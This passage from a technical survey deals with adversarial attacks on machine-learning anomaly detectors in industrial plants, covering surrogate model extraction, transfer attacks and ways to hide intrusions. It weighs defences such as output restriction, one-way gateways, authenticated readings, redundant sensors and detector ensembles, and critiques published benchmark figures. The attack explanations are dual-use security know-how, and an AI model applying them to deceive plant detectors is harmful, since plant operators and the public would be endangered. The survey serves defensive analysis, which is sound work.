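An attacker without plant data can send the target their own inputs, record its outputs and train a surrogate on the pairs. This is an extraction attack, or model stealing, as Wang and colleagues call it in *Beyond Boundaries*. Papernot and colleagues established the approach in 2016 and 2017 by showing that adversarial examples made on such a surrogate could fool a target whose workings the attacker had never seen. The surrogate can be more useful to the attacker than one trained on correct labels,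 because it also learns the target's mistakes.

An attacker learns a model faster if it returns scores rather than only decisions. If the three-sensor detector with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) returns its score, the attacker can work out all three weights from four queries: one with ordinary readings and three that each raise a different reading by 0.1. If raising the first reading by 0.1 raises the score by 0.08, the first weight must be 0.8. If the detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", the attacker has to find the value of each reading at which the alarm starts. Each query can halve the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Three sensors therefore take about 30 queries, many of which set off the alarm. Neural networks take far more queries in both cases, but the attacker still learns more per query from a score than from an alarm.

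The drawback of hiding the score is that engineers need it to set the threshold and operators may want to use it to see whether a situation is getting worse. One compromise is to show scores only on a workstation inside the plant and send only alarms to remote dashboards and suppliers.

Rate limits restrict how many inputs anyone can send in a given time. They suit a model that runs as an online service, such as a soft sensor hosted by its supplier, but a limit based on normal use may not be strict enough. A plant that requests one estimate a minute sends 1,440 requests a day, which is more than many query attacks need for one adversarial example. The operator can look for such attacks by checking whether the inputs in the query log match the sensor readings that the historian recorded at the time, as genuine requests do. An attacker's test inputs usually contain values that appear nowhere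 in the archive.

Neither measure affects an attacker who only observes the system. A detector that scores a new window every five seconds produces 17,280 scores a day, and an intruder who can read both the sensor data and the scores can train a surrogate on them without sending any queries. If the intruder could see only whether an alarm was raised, nearly all of the results would be "no alarm", which would reveal much less about the detector's threshold.

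Restricting outputs also does nothing to stop an attacker who trains a surrogate on leaked plant data, because the training requires no outputs from the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) explain that they study transfer attacks because they expect rate limits to counter most query attacks, whereas a transfer attacker contacts the target only to deliver the finished adversarial example.

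### The dispute over secrecy

Many security engineers object to any defence that depends on hiding its design. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Design details leak through staff and suppliers, and replacing a design takes much longer than changing a key. Secrecy also prevents independent testers from examining the design, and they might find weaknesses before an attacker does.

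Machine-learning models make this problem worse because they have no real equivalent of a cipher key. An attacker needs the exact key to decrypt anything useful, but can produce successful attacks on a model with secret weights by using a surrogate whose weights are quite different.

Fenaux and colleagues respond by modeling the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender deploys either an ordinary image classifier or a hardened one, which has been protected against adversarial examples, for instance by adversarial training. The attacker develops the attack on either an ordinary or a hardened surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, which the defender tries to keep low.

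To fill in the payoffs, the researchers used nine attacks and 181 models, 18 of them as surrogates. They ran the experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger images in a thousand classes. These are the payoffs for an attack named VNI-FGSM:

| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, hardened target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, hardened target |
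|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Correctly guessing whether a target is hardened helps the attacker against every target in the table. The hardened CIFAR-10 models misclassified 12.28 percent of images without an attack. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate raised that rate by only 3.4 percentage points, while attacks from a hardened one raised it by 17.2, about five times as much. The hardened surrogate's degree of robustness made no clear difference, so the attacker needs to know only whether the target is hardened, which a single sentence in a brochure could reveal.

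Fenaux and colleagues then compare two versions of the game. In the secret version, both sides choose at the same time. In the open version, the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds to it. The difference in the attacker's expected payoff between the two versions measures how much the attacker gains from openness.

On CIFAR-10, openness costs nothing against this attack. The hardened target has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so a sensible defender always deploys it and a sensible attacker expects that. On ImageNet, the defender's best choice depends on the surrogate, and it pays to be unpredictable. If the defender deploys an ordinary model with probability p, the attacker gains nothing from choosing one surrogate over the other when

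58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p).

The solution is p ≈ 0.215, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 36.07 percent. If the defender openly commits to a hardened model, this payoff rises by 0.34 percentage points to 36.41 percent.

The largest loss of security from disclosing a defence was 1.04 points across the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and in seven there was no loss. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues see this as evidence that openness can harm security, but such small differences would rarely justify hiding a defence from regulators or testers.

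Secrecy reduces the attacker's success only slightly because the game assumes an attacker who is well informed and reasons correctly. An attacker who wrongly expects an ordinary CIFAR-10 model succeeds 15.68 percent of the time instead of 29.47, so secrecy can lower the success rate by almost 14 points when the attacker guesses badly. Researchers made the same mistake in earlier benchmarks by using only ordinary surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues calculate that this understated the danger to the defender by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. A real attacker may not repeat it, especially against a plant whose operator has good reason to harden its models.

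An attacker can also reduce the effect of guessing wrongly whether the target is hardened. LGV, one of the nine attacks, continues to train the surrogate before using it, which may undo some of its hardening. With a hardened surrogate of average robustness, LGV made ordinary CIFAR-10 targets misclassify 92 percent of images and hardened ones 19 percent. The attacker gives up some success against hardened targets but hardly needs to guess which kind the target is.

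How much a defender loses by being open also depends on what it has to announce. In the study, an open defender must name one type of model. If it could instead announce the probability of 21.5 percent and keep only the result of the random draw secret, the attacker would still expect 36.07 percent with either surrogate, and the defender would lose nothing by being open. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw as the key. The result would be hard to keep secret in a plant that runs the same detector for years, since the attacker would have plenty of time to discover it.

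The experiments cover only image classifiers, so these effects may be larger or smaller for sensor data. An operator still risks little by leaving a defence out of brochures, as long as testers and regulators get the full design and the operator doesn't count secrecy as protection when judging whether the system is safe enough.

### Publicly downloadable models

Secrecy protects a system least when the system contains a model that anyone can download, such as an openly released time-series foundation model. These are large forecasting models trained on data from many fields, so they can predict a new series without further training. They appeal to plants that lack their own data and expertise. An anomaly detector can compare the model's forecast with the next reading and raise an alarm if the two differ too much.

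*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding such a detector to catch attacks that a conventional one misses. The detector uses Google's TimesFM without any training on plant data. An attacker can download the same model and use it as a surrogate, without needing the plant's archive or the target's outputs. The surrogate's gradient then matches the target's exactly, so cos φ equals 1 in Demontis and colleagues' formula. The attacker still has to guess the threshold, the preprocessing and how many past readings the model receives. But TimesFM forecasts each signal separately, so the attacker wouldn't have to keep false readings from different sensors consistent with one another to fool this detector.

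Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, measured what an attacker can do with the weights. They tested six models on eight datasets and calculated how much an attack increased the forecast error relative to its original size. These are their results for four models on an electricity dataset, averaged over different perturbation sizes and different numbers of altered readings:

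| Model | Increase in error, attacker has the weights | Increase in error, attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2,725% | 145% |
| TimeMoE | 19% | 37% |
| UniTS | 18% | 0% |
| Moirai | 31% | 6% |

Having the weights of TimesFM helped the attacker almost 19 times as much as being able to query it. For TimeMoE, queries helped more than weights, probably because the model passes each input through only some of its parts, which disrupts gradient-based attacks. Its low figure for attacks using the weights therefore understates how vulnerable it is.

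A larger forecast error on normal data would tend to cause false alarms. To hide an intrusion, the attacker has to steer the forecast towards the false or abnormal readings, so that the detector measures no difference. Zhang and colleagues also made forecasts drift, reverse their trend or change in scale as they chose. This is closer to what hiding an intrusion requires, but they didn't test an alarm system. The most sensitive inputs were usually the most recent ones. This helps an intruder in a plant, who can falsify new readings more easily than those the detector has already stored.

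These models may also miss undisguised intrusions. *On the Application of Time-Series Foundation Models for Detecting Long-Context Anomalies* tested two of them on three industrial control systems and found that they struggled with long-lasting anomalies, which are common in attacks on such systems. Operators should check whether the detector catches undisguised intrusions well enough before they worry about adversarial examples.

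Many operators will adapt a public model to their own data. Evidence on whether this helps against transferred attacks comes mainly from image models. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers on top of 21 public models and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. In each classifier, a public model served as the backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and new layers turned those features into a class.

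Their simplest attack uses only the backbone B. It looks for a small change δ that makes the features of an image as different as possible from the original ones, by maximising

1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ)).

The attacker doesn't need to know the classes, the training data or the added layers. If the features are wrong, the layers that depend on them will probably give a wrong answer. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describe similar attackers, who download a public model and know nothing about how its user adapted it.

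In one experiment, Arakelyan and colleagues compared an attacker who had only the backbone's weights with one who knew everything about the target's training except the weights. The attacker with the backbone's weights did at least as well on average. An operator therefore gains little by hiding the training data and settings if the attacker can work out which public model the target contains.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only 10 queries per image. They say such attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000, so the comparison is weak evidence. Their results on adaptation are more useful. When only a target's added layers had been trained for the new task, attacks made with other models built on the same backbone fooled it easily. Retraining all the weights made those attacks much weaker but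 helped less against the backbone attack, which they describe as highly effective with either training method.

An operator might at least keep secret which public model it uses. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), attacks built on one public image model had only moderate success against others, and they transferred unreliably even between models of the same family. But only a few time-series foundation models are in common use, so an attacker can prepare for each of them. A plant that picks a public model because it has little data of its own also loses much of the benefit of keeping that data private.

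### Access to the sensor signals

An attacker can't use even a perfect surrogate model without a way to send false values to the target. In their guide to securing connected factories, *On the adoption and deployment of secure and privacy-preserving IIoT*, Abdullahi and Lazarova-Molnar (2025) list authentication, access control and network segmentation among the available defences. They note that standards bodies' recommendations are often too general to apply directly to individual devices.

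Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only specified connections between them. An intruder in one pumping station can then alter that station's signals but not those of other stations. This weakens the attack but may not stop it, because a handful of false signals was enough to hide most anomalies on the WADI test bed. SCADA servers and historians also receive data from every zone, so an intruder who takes over one of them can falsify signals from the whole plant.

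A one-way gateway is a stricter barrier between the plant and the business network. It has a transmitter on the plant side, often a light source at the end of an optical fibre, and only a receiver on the business side, so signals can't travel back to the plant, whatever software runs at either end.

Suppose such a gateway sends 51 signals to the business network every five seconds. An intruder on that network can't send the PLC a command to open a valve, or send test inputs to a detector inside the plant, because there is no physical route back through the gateway. But the intruder can record every reading the gateway delivers. After 30 days they have 518,400 records and can train a surrogate on them.

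To use the surrogate against a detector inside the plant, the attacker needs another way in, such as a technician's laptop, an infected USB stick or an insider. If the detector runs on the business network, the attacker can alter the readings after they pass the gateway, without needing another way in, and hide a fault from the detector while the PLC continues to use the true values. Operators can limit the leak by sending only what the business needs. Hourly averages may be enough for a production report but would be of little use for imitating a detector that reads values every five seconds.

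Authenticated messages let the recipient check who sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it on the way. The sensor and the recipient share a secret key K. With each reading x and its running number n, the sensor sends a tag

t = MAC(K, n, x).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result, the tag, nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the reading if it differs from the one sent. This detects a change of one millimetre in a level reading as reliably as a change of one metre. The running number prevents the attacker from passing off old readings as new ones.

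An authentication tag protects a reading only between the device that creates the tag and the device that checks it. Many older sensors can't compute tags. If the PLC creates the tag instead, an attacker between the sensor and the PLC can change the value first. If the historian checks the tag and then discards it, an intruder on the historian can change the stored value before the model reads it. Authentication doesn't hide the readings, so without encryption an eavesdropper can collect them to train a surrogate. Someone can also make a sensor send a false reading with a valid tag, for example by warming a thermometer by hand.

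Redundant sensors can protect against false values of this last kind. Suppose three gauges measure the level in a tank. Two report 2.00 and 2.03 metres, and an attacker controls the third. If the model receives the median, its input stays between 2.00 and 2.03 metres whatever the third gauge reports. An average would give much less protection, since a third reading 30 centimetres too high raises it by 10 centimetres. With 2k + 1 sensors, the median stays within the range of the true readings if at most k readings are false.

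This protection fails if the attacker can falsify most of the gauges at once. If all three gauges report to the same PLC, an intruder on that PLC controls all three readings, and gauges of the same make may share a software flaw. Separate connections and different manufacturers reduce both risks but cost more to buy and maintain. Where a plant can't afford a third gauge, flow meters can partly replace it, because a physical consistency check can compare the reported level with the water that has flowed in and out.

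## Using several different models

A transferred attack loses part of its effect when the target differs from the attacker's surrogate model. Operators can therefore run several different detectors, so that an altered input that evades one may still trigger another. The benefit depends on how often the same adversarial example fools all the detectors, which can't be calculated from their separate failure rates.

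### What can differ between the models

The smallest difference between two models is the random seed, the number that determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed gives little protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considered releasing a retrained copy of a malware detector instead of the original, and found that adversarial examples made on a model with one seed still fooled a model with another. An attacker who trained several copies and looked for a change that fooled all of them needed smaller changes to the file.

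Larger differences between models help more, at least in theory. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that perform a task almost equally well in different ways. It proves that, for linear models, how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the two models are. In an experiment, the researchers attacked the best model and then searched the set for the model that performed best on the altered data. The stronger the attack, the less that model resembled the original. An operator would have the harder task of choosing the models before seeing the attack.

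Varying only the algorithm, for instance by running a random forest next to a neural network, is unreliable. In the charging-station experiment, attacks from a single neural surrogate also weakened tree-based detectors. Even a detector with hand-written rules can share weaknesses with a learned model. *FASER-IN* used a surrogate to attack a rule-based intrusion detector for industrial networks, and the adversarial examples succeeded 69.57 percent of the time against the surrogate and 56.52 percent against the detector. These percentages match 16 and 13 out of 23, so the test may have been very small.

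An operator can also train the models on different data, such as records from different seasons or production modes. Data from another plant would differ more, but a detector trained on it may not work well at the operator's own plant. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of public data from industrial control systems, reports that detectors typically perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. Most of the studies it covers use only one dataset, so there is little evidence on how much accuracy an operator would lose by using another plant's data.

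Giving the models different input variables has a more direct effect. Suppose one detector reads 25 of a plant's 50 signals and a second reads the other 25. An intruder who controls only five signals, all read by the first detector, can't falsify the second detector's inputs. If the intrusion disturbs the second group of sensors, the disturbance stays visible however good the surrogate is. But each detector covers fewer physical relations, so the operator has to keep closely related signals, such as a tank's level and inflow, together.

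Models with different time windows can together detect both slow and fast changes. If readings arrive every five seconds and an attacker raises the reported tank level by 1 millimetre each time, the reported level rises only 3 millimetres within a window of four readings. Over an hour it rises about 72 centimetres, which a detector with a longer window could detect. Preprocessing can also affect which changes a model detects. For example, a smoothing filter removes a change that alternates between positive and negative but lets a constant shift through.

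Buying from several suppliers often changes many of these properties at once. It doesn't guarantee any difference, because two products may use the same software library or public pretrained model. The operator has to ask what each product contains.

### Any alarm, majority vote or random switching

Suppose an attacker tries to hide intrusions from three detectors with transferred examples, and each detector misses 40 percent of them. If any single alarm counts, the attacker has to fool all three. If their failures are independent, this happens in

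0.4³ = 0.064,

or 6.4 percent of cases. If the system raises an alarm only when at least two detectors agree, the attacker has to fool only two, which happens in

3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

or 35.2 percent of cases. The vote is barely better than a single detector. If each detector missed 60 percent of the disguised intrusions, the vote would miss 64.8 percent and be worse than a single detector.

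Detectors that learned the same relationships don't fail independently. Suppose that 30 percent of the examples exploit a shared weakness and fool all three, while the detectors respond independently to the remaining 70 percent. Each detector still misses 40 percent overall, so its failure rate *q* on the remaining examples must satisfy 0.30 + 0.70*q* = 0.40, which gives *q* = 1/7. The share that fools all three is then

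0.30 + 0.70 · (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302.

The attacker now succeeds in about 30 percent of cases instead of 6.4, although no detector has become worse on its own.

The false-alarm column in the following table assumes that each detector raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal windows, independently of the others:

| Rule | Hidden intrusions, independent failures | Hidden intrusions, shared weakness | False alarms |
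|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| Any alarm counts | 6.4% | 30.2% | 3.0% |
| Two of three must agree | 35.2% | 33.9% | 0.03% |
| Random switching, one window | 40% | 40% | 1% |

With a new window every five seconds, a single detector would raise about 173 false alarms a day. The any-alarm rule would produce 513 windows with a false alarm, and the majority vote about 5. Operators can raise the thresholds to bring the any-alarm rule's false-alarm rate back to 1 percent, but each detector's own rate then has to stay below about 0.33 percent, and it will miss more real intrusions.

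The any-alarm rule also helps an attacker who wants to flood the control room with false alarms. If a transferred change has a 40 percent chance of causing a false alarm in each of three independent detectors, at least one will raise an alarm 78.4 percent of the time. Requiring a majority vote lowers this to 35.2 percent. Before choosing a rule, an operator has to decide whether hidden intrusions or false alarms would do more harm. One option is to log a single alarm for later review and call someone immediately only when two detectors agree.

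In random switching, the system runs one detector at a time, chosen by a secret draw. This doesn't help in a single window, where the attacker still succeeds 40 percent of the time on average, but it does help over repeated windows. If a disguise works on *k* of the three detectors and each detector responds the same way in every window, the disguise survives *n* draws with probability (*k*/3)ⁿ. A disguise that fools two of the three detectors survives ten windows 1.7 percent of the time. With independent failures, about 6.9 percent of intrusions would stay hidden for all ten windows, close to the any-alarm result but without the additional false alarms. With the shared weakness, about 30 percent would stay hidden.

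For a soft sensor, the operator can use the median of three models' estimates, which gives the same protection as the median of three level gauges. Fault classifiers can require all models to agree on a diagnosis and pass the other cases to a person. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) examines a defence of this type, called barrier zones, for classifiers that read ballots. The defence pairs a vision transformer with a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses.

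### Fourteen detectors under attack

The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues is the most direct source on how different industrial detectors respond to the same attacks. It covers 14 detectors, ten on the SWaT water treatment data and four on the BATADAL water distribution data. The researchers attacked them through surrogates and with their own query attack, CorrShift.

CorrShift changes a batch of consecutive readings, 60 on SWaT and 8 on BATADAL. It shifts each sensor's readings by a constant amount across the batch, up to 1 percent of that sensor's range, and leaves actuator signals unchanged. If two sensors usually rise together, it shifts them in the same direction, and if one usually falls when the other rises, it shifts them in opposite directions. The attack tries one such pattern per alterable sensor, observes the detector's output each time and keeps the pattern that causes the most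 errors. These errors are false alarms in normal periods and missed detections during intrusions.

The accuracy in the following table is the share of all samples that a detector labels correctly:

| Detector | Data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, CorrShift | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate, CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
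| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 0.85 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
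| Autoencoder with memory | SWaT | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Neural network with memory | SWaT | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.84 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

An accuracy of 0 means that the attack caused a false alarm for every normal sample and hid every intrusion. Such a complete failure is surprising for shifts of 1 percent, and the experiment would be worth repeating independently. Like other query attacks, CorrShift could set off alarms in a working plant during its trials.

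Ghosh and colleagues describe the support vector machine and the neural network with a smoothing filter as somewhat robust. But the support vector machine was not robust. Its detection rate rose to 1, while its accuracy and its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, both fell to 0.1214. These figures result when a detector flags every sample and 12.14 percent of the samples are attacks, so the attacker had flooded the control room with false alarms.

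The network with the filter did better. Its published precision and detection rate imply that it raised false alarms on about 37 percent of normal samples, compared with 0.5 percent without an adversarial attack. It would still detect nearly every intrusion, but operators might start ignoring its alarms.

The surrogate attacks were weaker than CorrShift on most detectors, but they could still do serious damage. A one-step gradient attack lowered the random forest's detection rate from 0.98 to 0.71. The published figures imply that false alarms rose from about 1.4 percent of normal samples to 59 percent. Ghosh and colleagues allowed much larger changes to normal samples (ε = 0.1) than to attack samples (ε = 0.001), which gave the attack more room to cause false alarms than to hide intrusions.

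Using an unusual algorithm for a detector did little to prevent surrogates from imitating it. The simplest surrogate, a small neural network, agreed with nine of the ten SWaT detectors in more than 98 percent of cases. No surrogate reached 95 percent agreement with any BATADAL detector, possibly because the BATADAL dataset has only 4,178 records, about a hundredth as many as SWaT.

### Does a different time window stop transfer?

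Ghosh and colleagues also made examples on one detector and tried them on another. They report these transfer rates, shown here with the share of samples that each target labels wrongly without an attack:

| Examples made on | Target | Data | One-step gradient attack | CorrShift | Target's errors, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with memory | Random forest | SWaT | 0.5142 | 0.9029 | 0.015 |
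| Decision tree | Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.1214 | 0.1214 | 0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.6675 | 0.7369 | 0.317 |
| Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.8964 | 0.9613 | 0.220 |

The convolutional network reads one time step at a time, while the other detectors in the table read windows of four steps. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently, and they recommend combining such detectors. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is one pair of detectors out of 102 possible pairs within the two datasets. They also say the effect holds in both directions, although they tested only one.

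The value 0.1214 is also suspicious because it is identical for two very different adversarial attacks and equals the accuracy and precision of the support vector machine that flagged everything. In the whole SWaT dataset, attacks make up 12.13 percent of the records. The convolutional network may therefore have classified every altered sample the same way, in which case it did not resist either adversarial attack. If it classified every sample as normal, it was wrong on the 12.14 percent that were attacks, and the transferred examples hid every intrusion. If it classified every sample as an attack and the table gives its accuracy by mistake, it was wrong on the other 87.86 percent.

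Only the individual predictions could show which explanation is right. There is another reason to doubt that the time window protected the network, at least from CorrShift, which adds the same constant to 60 consecutive readings. A detector receives that shift whether it reads one value or four. The two detectors also differ in their algorithm and preprocessing, either of which could have reduced transfer. A better test would change only the window length, try both directions and count missed intrusions separately from false alarms.

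The high rates in the other three pairs also need checking, because two of the targets make many mistakes without any attack. The paper's formula counts an example as transferred if it changes the output of both detectors. This excludes existing mistakes but includes examples that accidentally correct a mistake. If the researchers instead counted all wrong outputs, as the value 0.1214 suggests, existing mistakes inflate the rates.

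The size of this error has a limit. The decision tree was wrong on 31.7 percent of samples beforehand. Even if all of those mistakes are part of the 66.75 percent, the attack still changed

(0.6675 − 0.3172) / 0.6828 ≈ 0.51

of the samples that the tree had labelled correctly. The same correction gives between 51 and 95 percent for all six results in the three pairs. If the rates do count wrong outputs, the transfer is real and strong.

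However, most of the additional errors must be false alarms, because only 10 to 12 percent of the samples are attacks. If 90 percent of the random forest's outputs were wrong, at least 78 percent of all its outputs were false alarms. These rates are therefore much stronger evidence that an attacker could flood operators with alarms than that one could hide an intrusion. Under the any-alarm rule, adding detectors would make the flooding worse.

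### Hardened models can share weaknesses

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that hardening can make models more alike. Three hardened models may therefore not be safer than three ordinary ones. An ordinary image classifier often depends on faint patterns scattered across the picture, and another classifier may depend on different ones. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore such patterns and rely on the object itself, so two hardened classifiers may be sensitive to changes in the same places.

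The researchers marked each pixel as sensitive to an increase, sensitive to a decrease or insensitive, then compared the resulting maps between classifiers. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, while those of hardened classifiers consistently overlapped, even across different architectures.

They then tested transfer with changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range, on 500 images that all the models had classified correctly. A simple iterative attack made on one of four hardened classifiers fooled another in 5.8 percent of cases on average. The same attack fooled other ordinary classifiers in 2.8 percent of cases when made on an ordinary ResNet-50, and other hardened classifiers in about 4.5 percent when made on a hardened ResNet-50.

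That is an increase, but the rates are far too low to justify the paper's warning that breaking one hardened classifier exposes the whole family. With OPS, the strongest transfer attack in the study, the comparison reverses. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary models in 14.3 percent of cases and hardened ones in about 4.3 percent. Hardened models have fewer weaknesses, though they may share more of those that remain. An attack can't fool every model in a group more often than it fools the most resistant one.

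The warning is much more convincing for purifiers, which clean an input before an ordinary classifier receives it. The researchers made adversarial examples with one purifier and tested them on eight others, including blurring, image compression and generative models that reconstruct the image. On average, the examples got past these eight purifiers 79.5 percent of the time, and the rate was at least 58 percent for each.

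All of these systems used the same classifier, which probably helped the attack, although Wang and colleagues point out that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. Examples made with a simple averaging filter fooled one of the strongest purifiers only 7.4 percent of the time. The results suggest that an operator who puts three different filters in front of copies of the same detector gains little protection against an attacker who picks a strong filter for the surrogate. Wang and colleagues also argue that switching randomly between such similar defences fails, which agrees with the 30 percent in the three-detector example, but they didn't test a switching system.

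Mixing ordinary and hardened models seems to give better protection when an attacker can make only small changes. With changes limited to 4/255, as before, none of the seven attacks transferred between an ordinary and a hardened ResNet-50 in more than 6.4 percent of cases in either direction. At 16/255, however, examples made on a hardened Swin-B transformer fooled three ordinary classifiers of other designs in 68 to 79 percent of cases. An attacker who can make large changes may therefore get past the ordinary models and have only the hardened ones left to fool.

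### Matching the surrogate to the defence

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured how much an attacker gains from using the right type of surrogate. They tested attacks on ImageNet pictures, again with changes of up to 4/255. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a hardened one raised the success rate against hardened targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points. Against an ordinary target, this replacement lowered the success rate by 35.19 points. Fenaux and colleagues used the same pattern in their game between attacker and defender.

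Two of the attacks show what this could mean for a pair of detectors. GHOST creates many variations of a single surrogate. BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights by querying the target:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success against ordinary ResNet-50 | Success against hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| GHOST | Hardened | 17.95% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Ordinary | 81.08% | 1.26% |
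| BASES | Hardened | 17.94% | 12.55% |

If two detectors behaved like these classifiers and an alarm from either one counted, an attacker using GHOST could hide at most 8.16 percent of intrusions. This limit comes from the hardened detector alone. The ordinary one can lower the figure only if it catches some intrusions that the hardened one misses.

How a system combines its models matters as much as which models it uses. Djilani and colleagues also tested a defence that blends the outputs of a hardened and an ordinary model into one answer, which is meant to recover some of the accuracy on unaltered images that a model loses through hardening. The blend ranked second on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on white-box attacks, but against several black-box attacks it did worse than much older models with plain adversarial training.

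Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary model is the cause, because most of these attacks use ordinary surrogates. An attack that makes the ordinary model very confident in a wrong answer may outweigh the hardened model's answer. This can't happen with the any-alarm rule, because a detector that raises no alarm doesn't affect another detector's alarm. The ranking also shows that a good result against white-box attacks doesn't guarantee an equally good one against transferred attacks.

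Tests on network traffic support the same conclusion. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compared groups of intrusion detectors with their individual members. On a test set with transferred examples, the groups averaged 0.87 in balanced accuracy, which gives attacks and normal traffic equal weight however rare the attacks are. Some individual models, including LightGBM and a neural network, did better. All of the groups had performed well on unaltered traffic, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have revealed this weakness against transferred examples.

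*Deep Fusion* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack and a defence for industrial AI, both of which create extra variants of models and combine them. The attack does this to find changes that transfer, and the defence does it to make predictions more robust. On average, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 87.4 percent of cases. The paper is an early example of an ensemble defence presented as industrial, but its experiments used images, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on sensor data. The attacks and defences that researchers compare have also changed since then.

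### The cost of several models

Every additional detector needs its own training, threshold and documentation. When the plant replaces a pump or changes a product, the operator has to check all the detectors and probably retrain several. A detector that nobody updates will raise false alarms, and under the any-alarm rule each one becomes a false alarm for the whole system. Published accuracies help little in estimating this work, because none of the studies surveyed in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* tested detectors on a continuous stream of data as in a working plant, where gradual changes in the process and computing delays matter.

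Computing time varies widely with the type of model. In Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, a full robustness evaluation took 34 seconds for a decision tree on the small BATADAL dataset and almost 60 hours for a support vector machine on SWaT. The blended image model that Djilani and colleagues tested has 394 million parameters, about twice as many as the single hardened model at the top of the leaderboard. Switching randomly between models saves computing time during operation because only one runs at a time, but the operator still has to maintain all of them.

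The amount of testing grows faster than the number of models. To measure transfer in both directions, an operator has to test six pairs for three detectors and 20 for five. The operator also has to count how many examples fool the whole group, since that number determines whether the any-alarm rule works. Each extra supplier may also need plant data for training, which creates another copy that an attacker could steal.

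Adding a second detector usually brings most of the benefit. In the example with a 30 percent shared weakness and the any-alarm rule, it lowers the share of hidden intrusions from 40 to 31.4 percent. A third lowers it only to 30.2 percent and costs about as much to maintain as the second. If the shared weakness comes from a few sensors that all the detectors depend on, a plant with a limited budget would probably do better to run two detectors with different inputs than to add a third that reads the same signals.

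## Training and preprocessing that make a model harder to fool

Adding a second detector does not make the first harder to fool. To do that, operators can train the model on altered readings or process its inputs so that small changes have less effect. Both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered data. Some defences that withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model also fail against a transferred attack.

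### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. If small changes to the readings can disguise a sticking valve as normal operation, the model trains on the disguised readings with the label "sticking valve" until it recognises them. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022), in *RES-HD*, a study of bearing-fault classifiers, give the objective, which in the notation used so far is

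min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, and the average runs over the training windows x and their correct labels y.

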